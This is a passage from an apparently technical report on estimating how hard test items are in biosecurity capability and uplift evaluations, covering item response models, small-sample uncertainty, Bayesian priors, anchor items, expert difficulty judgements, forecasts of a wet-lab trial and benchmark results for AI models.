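In practice, evaluators know neither the abilities nor the difficulties, so they must estimate both from the same table. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a common procedure that starts with provisional abilities, such as the number of correct answers. It estimates the item parameters from those abilities, re-estimates the abilities from the item parameters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. If each step treats the current estimates as exact, the procedure amounts to joint maximum likelihood, which searches for the abilities and difficulties that together make the table most probable.

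Joint maximum likelihood is inconsistent, meaning that its estimates do not approach the true values as the number of experts grows. For example, on a test with two items, an expert who solves exactly one gets an estimated ability midway between the two difficulties, so the distance from that ability to either item is only half the gap between the items. To match the observed odds, the estimated gap has to be twice the true gap. If the true gap is 1 logit, the estimate approaches 2 logits as more experts take part.

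Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the general problem in 1948. Each new expert adds data but also another unknown ability, which the expert's few answers can't estimate precisely. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) gives this as the reason for avoiding the method, even with 1,000 AI models as respondents.

The error shrinks as each expert answers more items. A common correction assumes that a test with L items stretches the difficulties by a factor of about L/(L − 1), and divides the estimates by that factor. The stretch is 2% for 50 items but 20% for six. Expert tasks are often short, so the error is serious for them. On the invented three-item table, joint maximum likelihood puts the difficulties of A and C at −2.54 and 2.54, while the conditional method gives −1.51 and 1.51.

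Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the problem because abilities cancel out, but this works only for the Rasch model and its close relatives. Marginal maximum likelihood also works for the two-parameter model. It treats abilities as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over that distribution instead of estimating each person's ability. However, the distribution may have two peaks in a group of specialists and generalists, and ten people are too few to tell. *Redefining Item Response Models for Small Samples* takes a related approach, removing individual abilities from the two-parameter model and representing the similarity among one person's answers directly as a correlation.

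### How uncertain the estimates are

Each response carries an amount of information about difficulty equal to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is greatest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.09 when p is 10%, since a failure that everyone expected reveals little. Adding up the information from N experts of similar, known ability gives an approximate standard error for the difficulty:

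standard error of b ≈ 1 / √(N × p × (1 − p))

If five of ten experts succeed, the standard error is 0.63 logits. The 95% interval is ±1.24 logits, so an average expert's true chance of success could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. (The exact method gives 19% to 81%.) The table gives the same calculation for larger samples and a harder item.

| Experts | Margin if half succeed | Range for true success rate | Margin if one in ten succeeds | Range for true success rate |
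|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.24 logits | 22% to 78% | ±2.07 logits | 1% to 47% |
| 30 | ±0.72 logits | 33% to 67% | ±1.19 logits | 3% to 27% |
| 100 | ±0.39 logits | 40% to 60% | ±0.65 logits | 5% to 18% |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the experts' abilities were known, when abilities are about as uncertain as difficulties. Under the Rasch model the calculation is the same for both, so an expert who gets five of ten items right has an ability estimate with the same ±1.24-logit margin.

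The most widely used guidance on sample size gives similar numbers. Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, puts the standard error at about 2/√N for items that about half the sample can do, rising to 3/√N for items that nearly everyone or nearly no one can. To estimate a difficulty to within 1 logit with 95% confidence, evaluators need 16 to 36 people, depending on how well the items match them, and he suggests 30 for most purposes. For half a logit, the range is 64 to 144, and he suggests 100. Both recommendations are consistent with the table for well-matched items, but for badly matched ones, 100 people would give a margin of about 0.59 logits, slightly worse than the half-logit target.

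Linacre also gives a simpler rule: an item needs at least eight correct and eight incorrect responses before evaluators can be reasonably confident of its difficulty to within 1 logit, so ten experts are too few for any item. Experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and about 36 people would have to attempt an item of that difficulty to produce eight correct responses. An item that one expert in ten can answer would need 80. Linacre recommends increasing the sample by 10% to 40% if people worked under different conditions, as experts often do when they take part remotely.

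Some studies manage with fewer respondents, but they use AI models rather than people. Sun and colleagues found that 12 models were enough for stable estimates of difficulty on most of their benchmarks. They chose models that covered a wide range of ability and had them attempt each item up to 32 times, which human experts can't usefully do.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how evaluators will use the estimates. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, re-estimated the difficulty of exam items from samples of 30, 50 and 100 candidates. The item difficulties were quite unstable, but the candidates' ability estimates changed by no more than their standard error of 0.3 logits. Measurement Research Associates, a Chicago testing consultancy, likewise found that item difficulties estimated from a smaller sample were less accurate but separated candidates almost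 as well, with a reliability of 0.86 instead of 0.89.

Errors in the difficulty estimates for individual items partly cancel out when evaluators add up many items, so rough estimates are good enough for an uplift trial that compares two groups' total scores on a long test. An evaluator choosing three items of medium difficulty from a pilot needs more precise estimates, because each choice relies on the estimate for a single item. Evaluators can check how fragile their own results are by following another of Linacre's suggestions, which is to simulate 100 sets of responses from the estimated abilities and difficulties, analyse each set in the same way, and see whether the real results look typical of the simulated ones.

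### Fixing the discrimination

The easiest remedy for a small sample is to estimate fewer parameters. The two-parameter model estimates a difficulty and a discrimination for every item, but ten responses provide very little information about discrimination. The Rasch model holds discrimination fixed and estimates only the difficulty of each item.

Frederic Lord examined this trade-off in *Small N Justifies Rasch Methods*, a 1979 conference paper published in Weiss (1980), *Proceedings of the 1979 Computerized Adaptive Testing Conference*. A book chapter, *Small N Justifies Rasch Model*, followed in 1983. Lord compared the problem to predicting an outcome from five measurements. If their true multiple correlation with the outcome is 0.40, an equation fitted to only 60 cases typically predicts new cases no better than the average outcome does. Even though the equation has the right form, errors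 in its five estimated weights cancel out its advantage.

To test the idea on IRT models, Lord took 30 items from a vocabulary test given to 3,000 sixth-grade pupils and treated the items' estimated difficulties and discriminations as the true values. He built short tests from these items and calculated how accurately each model would estimate a pupil's true score. Although the two-parameter model was correct by construction, the simpler Rasch score could be slightly more accurate on tests of ten and 15 items when fewer than 100 or 200 people were available to estimate the item parameters. Even with the item parameters known exactly, the Rasch score on one ten-item test was still 85% to 93% as efficient as the two-parameter score at most of the abilities Lord examined.

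This supports using the Rasch model with ten experts, but only indirectly. Lord measured errors in people's scores, not in item difficulties, which he said still needed the same kind of study. He also assumed that nobody guesses. Bert Green, who discussed the paper at the conference, thought its conclusion inevitable but pointed out that all the simulated items in that session discriminated very well and measured a single ability. He asked what would happen with more ordinary items. Expert biology questions are likely to discriminate less well and measure more than one ability, since a pilot with six people can't remove every ambiguity.

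The Rasch model fixes discrimination at the same value for every item, so it cannot represent real differences in how well items separate strong experts from weak ones. An ambiguous item that both groups solve equally often will receive a difficulty estimate that looks as trustworthy as any other. Evaluators who use the model should therefore check the pilot recordings and interviews for signs that success on an item had little to do with expertise.

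### Priors and hierarchical models

Bayesian estimation combines the responses with a prior distribution, which the evaluator sets beforehand to describe which difficulties are plausible. Suppose the prior for an item's difficulty is a normal distribution centred on the experts' average ability, with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and one of ten experts succeeds. From the data alone, the estimated difficulty is 2.2 logits and the estimated success rate is 10%. With the prior, the most probable difficulty is about 1.2 logits, which corresponds to a success rate of 22%. If ten of 100 experts had succeeded, the same prior would have moved the estimated success rate only from 10% to 12%.

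A prior also gives a finite difficulty estimate for items that everyone or no one solves, for which the data alone give an infinite one. If none of the ten experts had succeeded, the most probable difficulty would have been about 1.6 logits, a success rate of 16%. That is a more sensible working figure than zero, but it comes mostly from the prior. A prior with a standard deviation of 2 logits would give a higher difficulty from the same ten failures. Evaluators should therefore repeat the analysis with at least two reasonable priors and report all the results.

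A hierarchical model estimates each item's difficulty as a compromise between that item's own responses and the average of all the items. The evaluator assumes that the difficulties come from one common distribution and estimates its centre and spread from the responses. The more similar the items' difficulties appear, the more strongly the model pulls each estimate towards the average.

König, Spoden and Frey (2020), in *An Optimized Bayesian Hierarchical Two-Parameter Logistic Model for Small-Sample Item Calibration*, tested how well a hierarchical model works with small samples. At least 500 respondents are usually recommended for the two-parameter model. They simulated tests of 25 and 50 items with between 50 and 500 respondents, generating 100 data sets for each combination, and found that the hierarchical model remained accurate down to about 100 respondents. Two popular least-squares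 methods did much worse. In some conditions, up to 43% of their runs gave unusable results, and with 50 items they gave no usable results for 50 or 75 respondents.

Even after a fivefold reduction, 100 respondents is far more than most biosecurity pilots can recruit, and König and colleagues did not simulate fewer than 50. Their simulated respondents' abilities followed a single normal distribution, and their answers fit the two-parameter model exactly, which makes estimation easier than it would be with real experts. Most of the benefit was in estimating discrimination, and the methods differed less in how well they estimated difficulty. With ten experts, a hierarchical Rasch model is more defensible than a hierarchical two-parameter model.

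Pooling biases difficulty estimates towards the average. A very hard item will look easier than it is, which matters most to evaluators looking for hard items. A more informative prior can help if it is accurate. *Using Item Parameter Predictions for Reducing Calibration Sample Requirements* (2026) proposes predicting difficulty from an item's wording and using the prediction as a prior, but acknowledges that such predictions are not accurate enough to replace real responses. They may be quite weak. When Paquin and Jain used a language-processing model to predict how hard AI models would find the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the predictions accounted for only about 13% of the variation in difficulty.

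### Linking experts who answered different items

None of these methods can place items X and Y on one scale if only virologists attempted X and only general microbiologists attempted Y, because any difference in scores could come from the groups' abilities or the items' difficulties. A Bayesian program would still produce an answer determined by the prior.

An anchor item that both groups attempt puts their results on the same scale. Suppose that eight of the ten virologists and two of the ten general microbiologists solve the anchor, and assume for simplicity that people within each group are equally able. The virologists' odds of success are four to one, so their ability is 1.39 logits above the anchor's difficulty. The microbiologists' odds are one to four, so their ability is 1.39 logits below it. Half of each group solved its own item, so X's difficulty equals the virologists' ability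 and Y's equals the microbiologists' ability. X is therefore 2.8 logits harder than Y, although both had a proportion correct of 50%. A typical general microbiologist would have about a 6% chance of solving X.

With one anchor, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of ±2.8 logits, so the two items might be equally hard. Five similar anchors would reduce the margin to ±2.0, but 20 would reduce it only to ±1.8, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ten attempts at X and the ten at Y. A handful of anchors is therefore worthwhile, but beyond that, evaluators would do better to use expert time for more attempts at the items they care about.

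Choosing the anchors is harder than deciding how many to use. The calculation works only if each anchor is equally difficult for people of equal ability in both groups. A virology anchor would exaggerate the virologists' general advantage if they had already met that problem at work. A question on basic laboratory arithmetic would be fair to both groups but might show no difference between them, even if they differed greatly in virology. Evaluators can guard against a bad anchor by using several on different subjects and checking whether they show a similar gap between the groups.

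Experts who answer both sets of items can also serve as the link. Linacre cites a 2025 simulation by Jiayi Liu and colleagues in which the make-up of this group hardly affected accuracy once the group had at least 30 members. A biosecurity pilot will have far fewer, so the choice of experts matters.

Evaluators who know each expert's specialty can put it into the model as a covariate, an extra piece of information about the response:

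P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b + g × s)))

Here s is 1 if the item is in the expert's own field and 0 if it isn't, and g is the advantage, in logits, of working in one's own field. If g were 1.5, an expert of ability 0 would have a 27% chance of success on an item of difficulty 1 outside their field and a 62% chance on one inside it. This adds only one parameter, but it assumes that the advantage is the same in every field. It also requires some experts to attempt items both inside and outside their own fields. The Virology Capabilities Test matched every question to the expert's specialty, so g can't be estimated from its expert scores alone.

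### One ability or several

All these models assume that each expert can be placed on a single ability scale. That assumption is doubtful when the tasks include virology, molecular cloning and computational analysis, since biologists differ in several distinct abilities. There may be no single order of difficulty either. In a pilot with eight virologists and two computational biologists, the computational items would look hard, whereas the virology items would look hard if the numbers were reversed.

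Paquin and Jain tested whether a single ability was enough to describe how AI models answer MMLU. Using 14,042 questions, they compared a statistical model with one ability against a model with two, one for science and mathematics questions and one for all the others. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, yet the two-ability model predicted unseen responses better. The abilities of specialised scientists could well be less closely related than those of AI models trained on broadly similar text, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

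A small expert pilot can't establish whether one ability scale suits both virology and computational tasks. If ten experts took a test in each field and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. Evaluators must therefore rely largely on subject knowledge to decide whether to use one scale. Separate scales for each field better reflect how scientists specialise, but they divide an already small number of responses. A compromise is to keep one scale with a covariate for specialty and report each item's estimated success rate separately for specialists and for others.

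Evaluators who want only the size of an AI benefit don't have to assume a single ability. Gerhard Fischer described a suitable model at the 1979 conference. In it, every person has a separate starting level on every item, and a treatment shifts those levels. The starting levels cancel out, as ability does in the Rasch model, so the estimate uses only the cases where a person failed once and succeeded once. If 15 attempts changed from failure to success after the treatment and five changed the other way, the estimated shift is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1 logits.

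Fischer's example was a study of three educational programmes for kindergarten children, which used 64 test items before and after the teaching. The analysis had to divide the items into three groups, covering naming, other verbal abilities and non-verbal abilities, because each programme's effect differed between them. The effect of AI assistance might likewise differ between virology and computation. However, expert studies can't reuse a task on the same person, so evaluators would need pairs of equally difficult tasks, and finding those would again require estimating difficulty.

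### Guessing, cautious answers and a test for face examiners

Guessing makes items look easier than they are. The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter, c, for the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose that half the experts answer a four-option question correctly, and that anyone who doesn't know the answer has a 25% chance of guessing it. Then only a third of them knew the answer, because a third plus a quarter of the remaining two-thirds makes a half. The Rasch model, which ignores guessing, would estimate the question's difficulty as equal to the experts' ability, which is about 0.7 logits too low. Ten experts are far too few to estimate the guessing rate, so evaluators should either fix it at the value implied by the format or use a format that makes guessing correctly unlikely. The Virology Capabilities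 Test uses such a format, since someone guessing at random whether each of six statements is true would get all six right only once in 64 attempts.

Differences in how people use the answer options can also distort estimates of difficulty. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test designed to address this problem, developed with forensic examiners in mind, who compare photographs of faces for courts and police. Earlier tests asked whether two photographs showed the same person. Someone who tends to answer "different" when unsure will do well on pairs of different people and badly on pairs of the same person, whatever their ability. Some tests also asked for a confidence rating, and examiners avoided the ends of the scale more than students did, perhaps because a confident mistake can have serious consequences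 in their work. As a result, many items appeared harder for the examiners, even though they were more able than the students.

Jeckeln and colleagues removed the option of answering cautiously. Each of their 225 items shows three photographs, two of one person and one of someone else, and the participant has to pick the odd one out. They gave all the items to 197 students, whose scores ranged from 37% to 89% with an average of 69%, and fitted a Rasch model. With that many people, the 95% margin for an item of average difficulty is only about ±0.3 logits. They could then divide the items into sets of known difficulty, so that an examiner could take different but comparable tests before and after training. In simulations, these smaller sets still gave reliable estimates of ability.

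Experts' caution creates a similar problem in biosecurity evaluations. An experienced biologist may answer that a question cannot be settled without more data, or may decline to commit to a plan that a less experienced colleague would write down. If such answers receive no credit, the item will look harder for the more experienced group. Asking participants to choose the best of several options removes some of the effect but brings back guessing.

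Guessing can cause problems in the face test itself. Guessing at random among three photographs succeeds 33% of the time, but the Rasch model that Jeckeln and colleagues used sets the guessing parameter to zero. On one of their example items, the model predicts that an average student has a 30% chance of success, slightly worse than chance. Average students may really do worse than chance on this item, because the researchers deliberately chose misleading combinations of faces, but the model may also fit the hardest items poorly.

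Because specialists were scarce, they estimated difficulty from people who were easy to recruit. They report that the estimates from students also worked for participants who were not students, but this does not show that the estimates hold for forensic examiners. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo caution that difficulty and discrimination depend on the population that supplied the responses. Biosecurity evaluators could similarly use graduate students to estimate the difficulty of harmless items, then give a few of the same items to PhD-level specialists as anchors. If the specialists found all the anchors easier by roughly the same number of logits, the students' estimates would be usable for them. If they found some anchors much easier and others no easier, evaluators would have to estimate difficulty separately for specialists.

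The published accounts of the Virology Capabilities Test and Anthropic's human studies give averages and percentiles, not item response theory (IRT) difficulties estimated from expert responses. Other evaluators may have estimated such difficulties. Evaluators who include the same few anchor items in each study could add later participants to one table of responses instead of starting again with another ten participants.

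## Using expert judgement and AI responses when data are scarce

Ten expert responses leave an item's difficulty uncertain by more than a logit in either direction, and many evaluators can't get ten. They can instead ask experts to judge how hard the item is, which takes minutes, while attempting it might take a day, or run many AI systems on it, which takes hardly any expert time. Neither directly measures how often the biologists in a study would succeed, so evaluators need to know how wrong each is likely to be.

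### The Angoff procedure

Professional examiners have long used judgements of difficulty to set pass marks. In their usual method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971, each judge estimates how candidates who are only just qualified would perform on each item. Judges commonly do this by imagining 100 such candidates and writing down how many would succeed.

Suppose five judges estimate a barely qualified person's chance of succeeding on an item at 25, 30, 40, 45 and 60%. The average is 40%, so the odds of failure are 60 to 40, and the item's difficulty is ln 1.5, or 0.41 logits, above that person's ability. The judges must first agree on who that person is. In a biosecurity study, it might be a microbiologist with a recent doctorate who has never worked with viruses. Judges who picture different people will disagree even if they understand the item equally well.

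Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested whether judges can make these estimates. They asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item science test. The teachers predicted the results of the whole group better than those of the borderline students, but weren't very accurate for either. The teachers had taught these students, an advantage that a virologist asked about hypothetical colleagues would lack.

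*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* compared eight judges' estimates of a borderline student's chance of answering each question correctly with an IRT model fitted to 358 students' answers on two 90-question tests. The estimates were off by 14 percentage points on average. If the true chance is 50%, an error of that size shifts the item's estimated difficulty by about 0.6 logits. If the true chance is 10% and the judge estimates 24%, the item looks about one logit too easy. The study measured how consistent each judge was from item to item, so it would not have detected a judge who was equally optimistic about every item.

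The wording of the question also affects judges' estimates. In *Standard setting anchor statements*, 15 judges rated the same tests using Angoff's question and an alternative. Their average estimate was 40.5% with Angoff's question and 53.0% with the alternative, a difference of half a logit. Meetings to discuss the ratings did not bring the two figures closer.

Adding judges is expensive, and it reduces random error but does not correct mistakes the judges share. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, recommends about 30 judges for a ten-item test and at least 15 for a test of 80 items or more. A biosecurity team that could recruit 30 suitable specialists would usually do better to have them attempt the items than to judge them.

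### Comparing items in pairs

Judges tend to be better at ordering items than at saying how many people will succeed. Paired comparison therefore asks only which of two items is harder. Several judges each compare many pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a scale:

chance that a judge calls A harder than B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_A − d_B)))

If nine of ten judges call item A harder than item B, the estimated gap in perceived difficulty is the log odds, ln 9, or 2.2 units. The formula looks like the Rasch model, but its units measure agreement among judges. If every judge correctly saw that A was slightly harder, the estimated gap would be infinite, even if 48% of people could do A and 50% could do B. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, therefore sees little justification for using these values as if they were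 Rasch difficulties. Evaluators need real responses to at least some of the items to convert perceived difficulties to the Rasch scale.

Benton compared judges' perceptions of difficulty with results from six mathematics papers for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. More than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper. The correlations between perceived and actual difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. For comparison, he repeatedly drew small samples of candidates and estimated the items' difficulty from their answers alone. The judges' comparisons were about as informative as one candidate's answers, and samples of five candidates almost always gave better estimates.

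Average scores on items that the judges considered equally hard still had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 22 points if Benton ignored the judges and assumed that every item was of average difficulty for its paper.

Some earlier studies reported much higher correlations, but Benton shows that a higher correlation does not always mean smaller errors. In one study of mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, predictions had a correlation of about 0.8 and a typical error of 18.9 points. In another, of a road haulage exam, the correlation was only 0.18, but the typical error was smaller, at 16.9 points, because the items differed less in difficulty. For a GCSE biology paper, his closest example to biosecurity, the correlation was 0.50 and the typical error was 20.3 points.

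The errors also don't reliably cancel out over a whole test. Benton split one mathematics paper into random halves 100 times, and in 28 of those splits the judges rated the easier half as harder. He suggests that researchers might get better evidence by having the same number of students take the test instead of asking experts to judge it.

For short questions, biosecurity evaluators should have specialists answer the questions rather than estimate their difficulty. For a task that takes two days, an expert could probably judge the difficulty of 30 drafts in the time needed to attempt one. Evaluators can then use expert judgement to choose quickly which drafts to pilot, as long as they don't treat the ranking as a measurement.

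### Forecasts before the Active Site trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey that directly tested this kind of judgement. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of novices in each arm would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

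| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts, median forecast | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| Virology experts, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate predictions. Their median forecast underestimated the difficulty of the combined tasks by 1.8 logits for the internet-only arm and 2.5 logits for the arm with AI. An evaluator who planned on a 30% completion rate would have expected about 23 successes in a control arm of 76 people, but the observed rate amounts to about five.

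Chance could account for some of the forecasting error, because few people succeeded. With about 76 people per arm, the exact 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is roughly 2% to 15% for internet only and 1% to 13% with AI. The full sample's forecast of 12% for the internet-only arm falls within that arm's interval, but the virologists' 30% does not. In the AI arm, even the superforecasters' 16% was above the interval.

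The ranking of the three groups is less certain than the overall optimism. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-values were 0.18 for the internet-only forecasts and 0.07 for the AI forecasts, neither of which meets the usual standard for significance. The ranking did hold in more than 75% of resamplings.

Small errors in judging each task may have added up to a large error in judging all three together. If the tasks were equally hard and success on one was independent of success on the others, a 30% chance of completing all three would imply a 67% chance on each, while the observed 6.6% would imply a 40% chance on each. A judge who was 1.1 logits too optimistic about each task would be 1.8 logits too optimistic about completing all three. Evaluators who ask for judgements of a long task should therefore ask about its parts as well.

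Experts do not always underestimate difficulty, so correcting their estimates by a fixed amount would be a mistake. van de Watering and van der Rijt (2006), in *Teachers' and Students' Perceptions of Assessments*, found that teachers in higher education judged the difficulty of few items correctly and tended to overestimate it. The forecasters were also predicting novices' performance. Virologists may predict other biologists' performance better, though a specialist predicting how a generalist would do on an unfamiliar technique faces a similar gap in experience.

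Showing judges some real results seems to help them estimate the overall level of difficulty. After learning the trial's outcome, 65 of the forecasters made forecasts for a repeat trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 7%, and half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. Evaluators can similarly give judges a few items with known success rates before a rating session. Hoffman et al. (2010) built such items into the rating scale and found correlations of 0.65 to 0.73 between the judges' average ratings and actual difficulty.

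AI systems can also judge how hard a question is for people, which is a different task from answering it. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten faculty members and five language models rated the same exam. The models' ratings correlated with observed difficulty at 0.55 and the faculty's at 0.44, but the study did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

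### AI systems as respondents

Evaluators can run the same items on dozens of AI models, several times each, and record the results in a table with one row per model and one column per item. They can fit the Rasch model to this table just as they would to a table of expert results. If 1,000 AI models attempt an item and half succeed, the 95% margin of error for its difficulty is about ±0.12 logits, a tenth of the margin for ten experts.

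Paquin and Jain checked this precision by randomly dividing their 1,000 models into two groups of 500 and estimating the difficulty of every MMLU question separately in each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. However, many of the models were closely related: the 1,000 entries contained 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of model family and size. Paquin and Jain consider this harmless for estimating item difficulty, but closely related models ended up in both groups, so the agreement is weaker evidence of precision than it would be between two unrelated sets.

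The models also need to solve some of the items, because a model that fails every item contributes nothing to the estimates. On tasks with long sequences of actions, most small models would fail nearly every item. For these tasks, Sun and colleagues used published results from between 15 and 66 leading proprietary models instead of the 12 models they ran themselves on other benchmarks.

Even precise estimates describe only how hard the items are for those models. A question that requires facts from 20 scattered papers may take a biologist a week but a model a few seconds, if the model learned the facts in training. A smudged image of a cell culture may be easy for the biologist to interpret and hard for the model. Testing more models would reduce the margin of error in the estimated difficulty for AI, but it would not bring that estimate closer to the difficulty for people.

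### Questions that no expert solved

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) lets readers compare how hard the same biological problems are for humans and AI. Specialists wrote 99 questions about real datasets, such as which gene had been disabled in a set of samples or which organ some cells came from. The answers came from known facts about the samples, so a question could have a definite answer even if no human could solve it. Up to five experts attempted each question. Anthropic called a question "human-solvable" if at least one of them succeeded and "human-difficult" if none did.

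| | Human-solvable | Human-difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at release in April 2026 | 76 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average score over five attempts | 77.4% | 23.5% |
| Share of the questions Opus 4.6 ever solved that it solved at least four times in five | 86% | 44% |
| Questions removed by July 2026 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5, score on the remaining questions | 90.1% | 49.4% |

Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at release, scored 30% on the 23 questions that no expert solved. Models did far better on the questions that at least one expert had solved, so what is difficult for humans and for AI clearly overlaps, but it is not the same. The experts solved 73 of the 90 remaining questions (81%), if a question counts as solved when any one of them succeeded. Claude Opus 5's two scores combine to about 82%. Despite the nearly identical totals, the model solved about half of the questions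 the experts missed and failed about a tenth of those they solved.

Anthropic found differences in method that help explain this. Its experts used algorithms and databases to identify features of the data, while Claude sometimes recognised a sequence directly or combined the data with what it had learned from published research. On at least one human-solvable question, this knowledge led Claude to the wrong answer.

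An item that no expert solves may be defective. Anthropic considered three explanations for its unsolved questions: the question was broken, the data did not contain the answer, or people lacked the knowledge to find it. It removed four broken questions before release, which left the 23. Each question writer had to submit an analysis showing that the relevant signal was in the data. As Anthropic acknowledges, confirming a known answer is much easier than finding it, so this check cannot show that a question is solvable.

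Later corrections supported the defect explanation. By July 2026, Anthropic had removed nine more questions after outside feedback. Across both rounds, it had removed ten of the 27 questions that no expert solved and three of the 76 that at least one expert solved. Unsolved questions may have received closer scrutiny, but the difference is large enough that an evaluator should suspect a fault in any question that a whole panel fails.

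The removals also make the models' progress harder to measure. If Mythos Preview never solved any of the six discarded human-difficult questions, its 30% on the original 23 would become about 41% on the remaining 17. More than half of the apparent rise from 30% to Opus 5's 49.4% would then come from removing those questions.

Bad luck can also make a sound question look unsolvable. If one expert in four can solve a question, the chance that all five experts fail is 0.75^5, or 24%. In a set of 99 questions that hard, about 23 would go unsolved. The models' much lower scores on the human-difficult set show that the two sets did differ, but some of the 23 human-difficult questions could easily belong with the other 76.

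When no expert solves a question but a model repeatedly reaches the recorded answer, that answer is probably correct and recoverable from the data. One success in five attempts is much weaker evidence, because five blind guesses with a one-in-ten chance each will include at least one success 41% of the time. An analysis that Anthropic had Mythos Preview carry out found that, among the questions Opus 4.6 solved at least once in five attempts, it solved 44% of the human-difficult ones only once or twice, compared with 9% of the human-solvable ones. If every model fails too, the question could still be either defective or just very hard.

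Experts can check a question without solving it. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that outside specialists reviewed 82 of 129 questions, assessing whether the problem was realistic, whether the data identified the target answer and whether the methods were appropriate. Biosecurity evaluators could do the same with any item that all pilot participants fail, by showing the answer and the intended reasoning to a specialist who did not write the item. The item is probably hard if the specialist accepts both, but it needs revision if the specialist can defend another answer.

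Models may also refuse to answer biosecurity questions. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports scores for 30 models, from 43% to 81%, and counts a refusal by a biology filter as a failure. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, since a refused user gets no answer, but it distorts estimates of item difficulty. If a model could solve an item 80% of the time but refused half the requests, its recorded success rate would be 40%, and the item would look 1.8 logits harder than it is. Refusals are probably most common on the items that sound most dangerous, so evaluators should record refusals separately or use a version of the model without the filter.

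### Turning judgement into a prior

Judges' estimates of difficulty are most useful as a prior in an IRT model, where even a few real responses can correct them. The average estimate sets the centre of the prior, and the evaluator has to choose its standard deviation. A smaller standard deviation gives the estimates more weight relative to the responses.

In this invented example, judges say that 40% of the biologists in the reference population would succeed on an item, which puts its difficulty 0.41 logits above their average ability. Eight biologists then attempt it in a pilot and one succeeds, so the pilot alone suggests a success rate of 12.5%. The table shows the most probable success rate after combining the two, assuming for simplicity that all eight have average ability.

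| Standard deviation of the prior | Roughly how many responses it is worth | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 16 | 31% |
| 1 logit | 4 | 23% |
| 2 logits | 1 | 16% |

The middle column is calculated from the information in each response, which is at most 0.25 and reaches that maximum when half the participants can do the item. A prior with a standard deviation of s has information of 1/s², so it counts as much as 4/s² responses to such an item. An evaluator who chose a standard deviation of 0.5 logits would give the judges' opinion the same weight as 16 real attempts.

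A standard deviation of about 2 logits is a sensible default. A prior that wide provides about as much information as one response, which is roughly what Benton found judgement to provide, and it makes the virologists' 1.8-logit error unsurprising. Evaluators can justify a narrower prior if earlier results have established the average difficulty of similar items. Benton's typical error of 20 percentage points corresponds to about 0.8 logits near the middle of the scale, but most of that accuracy came from knowing the average for the paper.

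Pilot data automatically come to outweigh the prior as responses accumulate. Once an item has the eight correct and eight incorrect responses that Linacre recommends, the evaluator can estimate its difficulty without expert judgement.

Evaluators should act earlier on an error that the judges share, which is easiest to see across all the items together. Suppose the judges estimated a 40% success rate for each of ten items, and eight biologists attempted every item. If the judges were right, a given item would have one success or none 11% of the time, so one such result would not be surprising. But 12 successes in 80 attempts, when the judges' estimates imply 32, would be very hard to explain by chance unless the pilot group was unusually weak. The evaluator should then make all ten priors about 1.3 logits harder, to match the observed rate of 15%, and keep only the judges' view of which items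 are harder than others.

Pilot results should not replace the judges' difficulty ratings if the pilot data are faulty. Participants may succeed often because they used AI without disclosing it, or rarely because they were recruited from the wrong specialty. The judges need to rate the new version after any change to an item or its time limit.

AI responses can also supply a prior for an item's difficulty, once evaluators have some items that both models and experts have attempted. They use these shared items to convert AI difficulties to the human scale and to measure how much the two still differ. If the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the prior must be at least that wide, so it carries about as much information as two expert responses, even if 1,000 models attempted the item.

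## Measuring the difficulty of long tasks scored by rubric

A biologist who spends 16 hours writing a laboratory protocol produces one attempt at the task. Twelve such attempts would take 192 hours, enough time for 768 attempts at 15-minute questions.

Evaluators learn more from each protocol by grading it against a rubric with many lines, but rubric lines differ from separate quiz questions. Many carry partial credit. Graders have to interpret prose, so the score depends partly on who grades it. The lines also depend on one another, because a bad decision early in a protocol can spoil later steps the writer would otherwise have got right.

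This dependence makes a small sample look large. Item response theory assumes that two people of equal ability have the same chance on a given item, whatever happened on the other items. In a protocol, that is often false. Suppose 12 participants each face 18 rubric lines, which gives 216 results. The number of independent results that would be equally informative about the average success rate is

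effective number = total results / (1 + (lines per protocol − 1) × correlation)

If results within a protocol have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 35.

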